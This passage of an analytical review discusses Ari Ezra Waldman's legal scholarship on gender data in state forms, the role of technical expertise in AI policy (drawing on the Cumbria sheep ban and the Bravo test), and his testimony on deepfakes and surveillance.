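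For the study he published as *Opening the Gender Box* (2024), Waldman went to the people who write forms to learn why they are designed as they are. He sent 138 public records requests to health, labor and motor vehicle departments in 45 states and the District of Columbia, leaving out five states that accept requests only from their own residents. Twenty-four departments in 12 states sent documents. He also interviewed 76 civil servants, 44 by telephone and the rest by email. The data-sharing agreements for the earlier article came from separate requests to election, motor vehicle and licensing offices.

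Many of the questions had no particular reason behind them. An official in South Carolina had "no idea why" the state's swimming pool incident report asks about gender, and assumed nobody had reconsidered the question since the form appeared. Others said the forms' designers had left long ago. Three interviewees were openly hostile to outside advice on gender, but far more were puzzled that anyone would need advice on something they considered obvious.

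Procedure made a big difference to how forms changed. In New York's labor department, a change goes to a committee of experts and then through several rounds of comments, which can take months. In North Dakota, a physician in the disease control section wanted forms for HIV and other infections to ask about gender identity. The physician asked how to do this and was told "just do it", and at least four new forms followed. New ideas usually came from outside the office. A Tennessee health official added an "Other" category to hepatitis forms after visiting colleagues in neighboring states. Another Tennessee official at first found it odd to ask X-ray technicians for their sex, but learned from coworkers to leave the question alone.

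Money and software also limited what officials could do. Many states copied inclusive questions about HIV from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in some cases because their funding depended on it. Utah had a $187 million contract for a new Medicaid system. State staff briefly discussed changing the gender question, then gave up because the system allowed only two answers. Wyoming's Medicaid forms had the same limitation.

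The Utah case is probably the best causal evidence in the project, because officials considered a change and could name what stopped them. It also complicates the earlier argument, because the software determined the form, whereas in Toby's case an answer on a form triggered the software. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron had argued that automation erodes officials' discretion, and Waldman had replied that discretion survives in the design of forms and contracts. In Utah, whoever bought the system had already exercised most of that discretion, leaving little to the staff who handled the forms.

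The two articles are also in some tension over law. In his CV, Waldman presents the interview study as a challenge to scholars who explain gender questions by formal law, transphobia or an agency's mission. In the earlier article, he presents the results as products of law. He can hold both views only because he counts officials' everyday choices as law. He recommends both lobbying legislatures and training the people who write forms, but a reader choosing between them needs formal law and officials' choices kept separate.

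The interviews can't establish which pressure matters most. Officials who agree to discuss gender questions with a law professor may be more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and those who answered by email had more time to give a safe reply. Some officials were guessing about decisions made before they arrived. The records show which data agencies agreed to share, but not how often a gender mismatch led a system to deny somebody a benefit. Neither article provides that number, which would be the best measure of how much harm these systems do.

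### Better questions or fewer questions

In *Legibility Double Binds*, a 2024 article in the *Boston University Law Review*, Waldman argues that adding more options to forms that offer only two can make things worse for the people those forms exclude. He describes a dilemma in which people missing from the state's data lose recognition and services, while those included become easier to monitor and discriminate against. For instance, if a nonbinary person registers to vote under an accurate description, their registration may no longer match their other documents.

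Waldman places this within what he calls neoliberal governmentality, in which government adopts market methods, such as efficiency targets and risk scores, and gets people to cooperate by offering them choices. On this view, an inclusive form entices people to supply the data that others will use to sort them. He suggests that governments should perhaps drop the questions.

The practical part of this argument is convincing. Using gender to verify identity depends on the assumption that gender never changes, and extra boxes don't fix that. The theory fits less well, because Toby was not enticed into anything. His employer ticked the box, and he needed the money. Many of the forms in Waldman's collection are compulsory, so it is hard to see what the appearance of choice explains. The article is also a conceptual argument with no new data, so it can't show that people who disclose more on inclusive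 forms end up worse off.

Waldman acknowledges that dropping the questions has drawbacks. Lawyers for transgender sex workers want better arrest data because judges give less weight to anecdotes about police profiling. Health departments need to know which groups are getting sick. Scholars disagree about the remedy. Lila Braunschweig favors abolishing state gender registration, and Davina Cooper and Flora Renz argue that the law could police discrimination without it. Jessica Clarke would decide case by case, since detailed data could expose discrimination in one setting and help imprison people in another.

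Waldman's proposal in *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State* is close to Clarke's. He argues that the state should consider whether it needs gender data, collect it only for purposes that benefit gender-diverse people, and then ask for it inclusively. This seems better than a general ban because it would remove sex from most identity checks, where it does little good, but keep it in disease surveillance.

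### The federal change of course

In October 2021, the State Department issued its first passport with an "X" in place of male or female. But on January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which defines sex as male or female and unchangeable. The order requires federal agencies to offer only those two options on forms that require a person's sex, and bars them from asking about gender identity. That November, the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce a matching passport policy while a lawsuit against it continued.

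At the federal level, the order explicitly makes the data binary, so it is much easier to settle whether law is the cause. Its effects on the states are less certain. Waldman's interviewees said inclusive HIV questions had reached them through CDC forms and funding conditions, which could now be used to discourage such questions. The order may also create more mismatches like Toby's. A transgender man with an "M" on his state license can now receive a passport with an "F", and any system that compares the two could flag him for the difference.

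## Historical cases, interviews and testimony on AI policy

The developers of Colorado's fraud-detection software probably knew a great deal about matching databases, but they seem to have known much less about how a transgender man's records come to disagree with each other, which Toby P. or an experienced caseworker could have explained. In his recent work, Waldman asks more broadly whose knowledge should count when governments make rules for AI. He disagrees with the common view that it should mainly be technology expertise, meaning knowledge of building, designing and coding information systems.

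### Advocates who helped write a bill

For *Civil Society and the Crisis of Privacy Law* (2025), Waldman studied the nonprofit groups that helped draft the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 federal bill that never became law. He interviewed what he calls "key players" in the process and drew on public reports and previously undisclosed documents. He wanted to know how the advocates understood their own expertise and used it in the negotiations.

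Waldman found that existing law and the way Congress handles privacy limited the advocates by influencing what kind of experts they tried to be and which proposals they made. In his view, the resulting bill was poorly suited to the privacy problems of AI. He draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who described how scientists work within a shared framework until too many results fail to fit it. For Waldman, AI shows that privacy advocates need a new framework too. The 2024 PLSC program lists an earlier draft under a blunter title, "Compromised Advocates".

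Interviewing participants is a good way to learn why a group dropped a demand or never made it, though people who negotiated a failed bill may prefer to blame the constraints they faced. The claim about AI is harder to check because the bill never took effect, so the claim rests on Waldman's reading of the text. His position as chair of EPIC may have helped him get interviews, but it also gives him a stake in how such groups look, although his conclusion is unflattering to them.

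### Why listen to technologists?

*Challenging Technology Expertise* (2026) disputes the assumption that regulators need to know how a technology works to regulate it effectively, as summarized in the program of PLSC (2025). Waldman finds this assumption in much technology law and policy. He says people seldom spell out their reasons for giving technologists priority. He examined those reasons and judged many of them incoherent or biased toward particular values or interests.

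One practical reason for involving technologists is that legislators who misunderstand a technology write bad laws about it. At a congressional hearing in March 2024, Carl Szabo, general counsel of NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, complained that some state bills defined AI so broadly that they would cover a calculator or a refrigerator, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. That is a real problem, but Szabo, a lawyer, only needed to know roughly how AI differs from a calculator to notice it, not how to build either one.

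It is less clear whether Waldman thinks regulators can do without technical knowledge or just need other knowledge as well. The conference summary suggests he thinks they can do without it. But in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer* (2026), he says that setting the danger zone for a nuclear test does require nuclear physics, but that physics is "not the only necessary piece of the puzzle". This more modest claim is much easier to defend. Mittelsteadt made a similar claim in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), arguing that some AI expertise is necessary but that policy led only by technologists will have blind spots. He was writing for the Mercatus Center, which generally favors light regulation, so doubting technologists doesn't commit anyone to supporting stricter rules.

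Waldman, however, sees the two issues as connected. He believes that technologists and their lobbyists already have too much power in Washington and are using it to deregulate. One of his examples is House Republicans' 2025 proposal to ban state regulation of AI for ten years.

### Three weeks in Cumbria

Waldman's essay describes two cases in which governments relied on nuclear scientists and other people suffered as a result. The longer account begins with the explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986. On May 2 a radioactive cloud passed over Britain, and rain left cesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Four days later the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that the cloud posed no risk to health in the country. By the end of the month, the agriculture ministry had found lamb with cesium far above the European limit. On June 20 the government banned the movement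 and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and North Wales.

The ministry said the ban would last three weeks. Its physicists knew how fast cesium decays and knew of studies in which the soil soon locked it up, so that new grass stopped absorbing it. But those studies had used alkaline clay. The Cumbrian uplands have acidic, peaty soil and a lot of rain, conditions in which cesium spreads and recycles. Levels rose in some places and stayed the same everywhere else. The advisers urged farmers to keep their contaminated sheep for just a few more weeks. They were wrong again, and the government did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

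The farmers had anticipated some of this, warning that the three-week plan didn't account for their soil or how their sheep grazed. When government scientists fenced in sheep for testing, farmers objected that the experiment would be useless because the animals normally roamed freely. The scientists also recommended moving flocks down the mountainside, where cesium levels were lower, without realizing that this was impractical. One farmer complained that the scientists thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". Many farmers already distrusted the government over contamination from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site.

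In the abstract of a related paper, *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, Waldman says the farmers predicted years of contamination, if not a decade, whereas the essay itself describes only warnings. The difference matters because noticing that an estimate ignores something important is much easier than producing a correct one. Most of the sociological evidence comes from Brian Wynne, who studied the case from the 1980s on, and Waldman adds no fieldwork of his own.

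The story also supports technical expertise more than Waldman allows. The physicists most needed to know how cesium behaves in peat, and a soil scientist could have told them. The farmers' knowledge was indispensable for other things, such as where sheep go and whether anyone can move them.

### Outside the danger zone

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The scientists had overlooked part of the reaction, and the explosion was twice as powerful as any had predicted. The Atomic Energy Commission went ahead with the test despite notices of unfavorable winds. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon #5*, which was fishing outside the danger zone. The crew had left port before news of the test came out.

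The 23 men needed six hours to haul in their gear while radioactive ash fell on them, and all became ill. American doctors expected them to recover within a month. Kuboyama Aikichi died that September, and others died later. Eighteen days after the test, the United States made the danger zone eight times larger.

This case fits the argument less well than Cumbria does. The physicists made a mistake in physics, so one cause of the disaster was too little knowledge of the relevant kind. Someone had already supplied the missing knowledge about the weather, but the people in charge ignored it.

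### What Waldman takes from the two cases

Waldman argues that expert advice always reaches decisions through institutions, and that experts adapt to them. They may play down their uncertainty because a minister wants a definite answer, or emphasize some of the data so that they continue to be consulted. He would design these institutions to serve the public. He doesn't think governments can solve the problem by insulating experts from politics, because decisions such as banning the sale of sheep are political. The historian Zuoyue Wang has argued that scientific advice to postwar presidents often served the public because scientists and politicians broadly agreed on the goals of nuclear policy. Waldman doubts that today's politics allows such agreement, but says governments could at least look beyond profit-seeking industries for their advisers.

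He also argues that both nuclear technology and AI are sociotechnical systems, in which technology works together with people, institutions and a particular setting. No single field covers all of that. The political scientist Priscilla Regan counted seven groups with some claim to expertise on privacy in mobile apps alone. For AI, Waldman wants governments to hear from community advocates, labor organizers, outside auditors and people with lay expertise. He says less about what to do when these groups disagree, though officials with many advisers can usually find one who supports what they already want to do.

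Finally, Waldman argues that some uncertainty cannot be removed. A risk assessment assigns probabilities to outcomes that someone has already thought of. The sociologists Michel Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe call risk a "false friend" because a calculated figure makes the dangers seem well understood. In Cumbria, readings varied over short distances, and the scientists could not decide where to take samples. But their biggest mistake was using results from the wrong soil, which better research could have corrected. Cumbria is therefore a better example of overconfidence than of uncertainty that nobody could have reduced.

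### From fallout to AI

The soil tests have a close parallel in AI. Suppose a company tests a diagnostic system on patients at one hospital and sells it to another with older patients and messier records. The test results may be accurate but of little use in predicting how well the system will work at the second hospital. A nurse there might notice the problem before the engineers do, even without understanding the model.

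The comparison is weaker in other respects. Officials could measure cesium in a sheep, and those measurements eventually proved the physicists wrong. Harm from AI often can't be measured this way, for example when fraud-detection software wrongly flags people. AI also changes after rules are made, because companies update their systems and users find ways around restrictions, while cesium stays the same. These differences make confident forecasts about AI even riskier, which supports Waldman's argument, but they also make it harder to know whom to believe.

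The nuclear experts worked for governments, whereas Waldman's main complaint about AI policy is that governments listen to people whose companies profit from the technology. We learn little about that from either case. He also chose both cases as cautionary tales. Two failures can show that technical advice sometimes goes badly wrong, but not how often it does or how often local people are wrong. To learn that, he would have to choose cases without knowing how they turned out.

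Waldman rejects relativism, the view that any claim to knowledge is as good as any other, though critics could accuse him of it. He worries about it himself, citing politicians who deny science and spread misinformation. He argues that expert knowledge is not "pure politics" just because institutions filter it, and he doesn't want just anyone drawing danger zones. This answers the charge, but a minister in June 1986 couldn't have used it to decide whether to believe the physicists or the farmers. A sensible minister could have treated the farmers' objections as claims to check, starting with the soil. Waldman says he does not have all the answers, and he plans further work on ignorance and indeterminacy.

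### Precaution or restraint

Waldman concludes that technology policy should "err on the side of abundant precaution". He means that governments should act to prevent a serious and likely danger before they have complete data. His model is environmental policy, and he cites work on how the US workplace safety agency regulated benzene. That precedent is awkward because the Supreme Court threw out the agency's stricter benzene limit in 1980, ruling that the agency had not first shown a significant risk.

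The sheep ban was a precaution, and it harmed farmers. Waldman responds that an honest forecast would have let them plan for a long disruption. In the *Lucky Dragon* case, he suggests that a larger danger zone might have saved lives. The larger zone would have helped only if the crew had heard about it.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which is not a reply to Waldman, Gregory Dickinson also starts from the view that nobody can forecast technology reliably, but he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that legislatures should do less. He argues that existing general laws can cover new technologies and that judges can adapt them case by case. Early legislation, he says, has hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant for it.

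Waldman's own research gives some support to the worry about capture. In *Industry Unbound*, he showed how companies turned a strong privacy law into paperwork. He takes this as a reason for firmer rules, while Dickinson would see it as a reason for fewer. Precaution makes most sense where the harm is severe and permanent, which is a narrower rule than the one Waldman proposes. If an AI system overcharges customers, a court can order refunds, so waiting for evidence does relatively little harm. A court can do far less for someone whose faked nude pictures have spread online.

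Waldman does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Deepfakes before Congress

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Waldman and the law professor Mary Anne Franks wrote about deepfakes and free speech in 2019, and he testified about deepfakes before a House subcommittee on March 12, 2024. Franks gave the subcommittee a written statement, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (Franks, 2024), as president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative. Waldman sits on the group's board but said he was speaking as an academic.

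In *Addressing Real Harm Caused by Deepfakes*, Waldman (2024) asked Congress to prohibit the intentional distribution of sexually explicit, photorealistic material that appears to show an identifiable person, without that person's consent. He wanted civil penalties and, despite his concerns about putting more people in prison, probably criminal ones too. His main reason was that a shared image is practically impossible to remove completely, so the law has to deter people from sharing it in the first place. He said he had seen this in his own experience and that of clinic clients.

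At the hearing, Szabo said that AI was already "heavily regulated" because laws against fraud and harassment apply whatever tools the offender uses. He cited the AI-generated robocalls that imitated President Biden in New Hampshire, which were already illegal. Waldman replied that enforcing current laws was not enough. Another witness, whose daughter's classmates had made fake nudes of her and other girls, said the school had suspended one boy for one day. Szabo agreed, however, that the law on child sexual abuse material had gaps, and his association was helping states write laws on nonconsensual deepfakes.

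Waldman did not see the First Amendment as an obstacle to his proposal. Fraud and defamation have long fallen outside its full protection, and laws against forgery and impersonation have raised no serious constitutional objection. This reasoning works well for fakes that viewers take to be real, but less well for images on a website that openly advertises them as fake, which deceive nobody but which his proposal would also cover. In response, his written testimony cites the federal ban on "morphed" child pornography, which combines real children's faces with adults' bodies. However, courts give the government much more room to protect children than adults. His argument about the victim's dignity fits openly advertised fakes better than the comparison with forgery does.

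In 2025, Congress passed a law along these lines, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Many people had campaigned for a law like this, so it would be wrong to credit Waldman's testimony in particular.

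UC Irvine Law's list of his press coverage includes stories in Axios and Fast Company about people using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualized images of women and girls. The ban on intentional distribution that he asked for at the 2024 hearing would cover a Grok user who posts such an image, but it would not clearly cover the company whose product made the image or a user who keeps it private. At the same hearing, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children asked Congress to consider making AI platforms liable when they facilitate the creation of child sexual abuse material.

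### Surveillance in California

The same list includes two *Los Angeles Times* stories from 2026 about facial recognition at Disneyland, a technology Waldman had wanted to ban since at least 2021. In March 2026 he testified at a California Assembly hearing on mass surveillance. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened by saying that more than 4,000 data brokers were profiting from personal information and that AI could now combine that information, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

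In *Testimony of Ari Ezra Waldman*, Waldman (2026) argued that surveillance burdens some people more than others. One of his examples was Matthew, whose impersonator on a dating app sent strangers to his home for sex. The company told him it could do nothing. Waldman also stressed that the data that companies collect for advertising can end up with the government. That same day, 404 Media had reported that immigration authorities used location data from online ads to track people they wanted to arrest. These cases show how the harm happens, but not how common it is or how much more often it affects some groups than others.

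Waldman asked California for an aggressive regulator that would monitor companies continuously instead of collecting impact assessments and filing them away. He said the state should limit what data products can collect, make it harder for government to get privately held data, and hold companies accountable for disparate impacts, where their products affect minority groups worse than others.

Waldman also warned the committee against "fairness through awareness", the idea in computer science that an AI system can treat groups more fairly if it takes their differences into account. He called it a smokescreen for collecting more data. A regulator usually can't find a disparate impact without some information about who belongs to which group, though people at risk from surveillance are understandably reluctant to provide it. The limits he proposed for gender data would work better than a refusal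 to collect anything. A regulator could, for instance, let auditors use the data to test for discrimination and forbid the company to use it for anything else.

### Forthcoming work on prediction

Waldman has two more articles on related subjects due in 2027. *The Law of Prediction* will appear in the *Florida Law Review*, and *Law, AI, and the Reference Class Problem* in the *Yale Law Journal Forum*. UC Irvine Law has so far given only their titles. The reference class problem is an old one in statistics. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a prediction about a person depends on which group the forecaster uses. A 25-year-old nurse with one previous arrest may look risky compared with other nurses and quite safe compared with other people who have been arrested. Software that predicts whether she will commit a crime has to use some comparison group, and no amount of data about her will settle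 which one is right. The second article's subtitle, "Beyond Adversarialism", suggests that Waldman doubts whether two opposing sides in court are best placed to resolve the problem.
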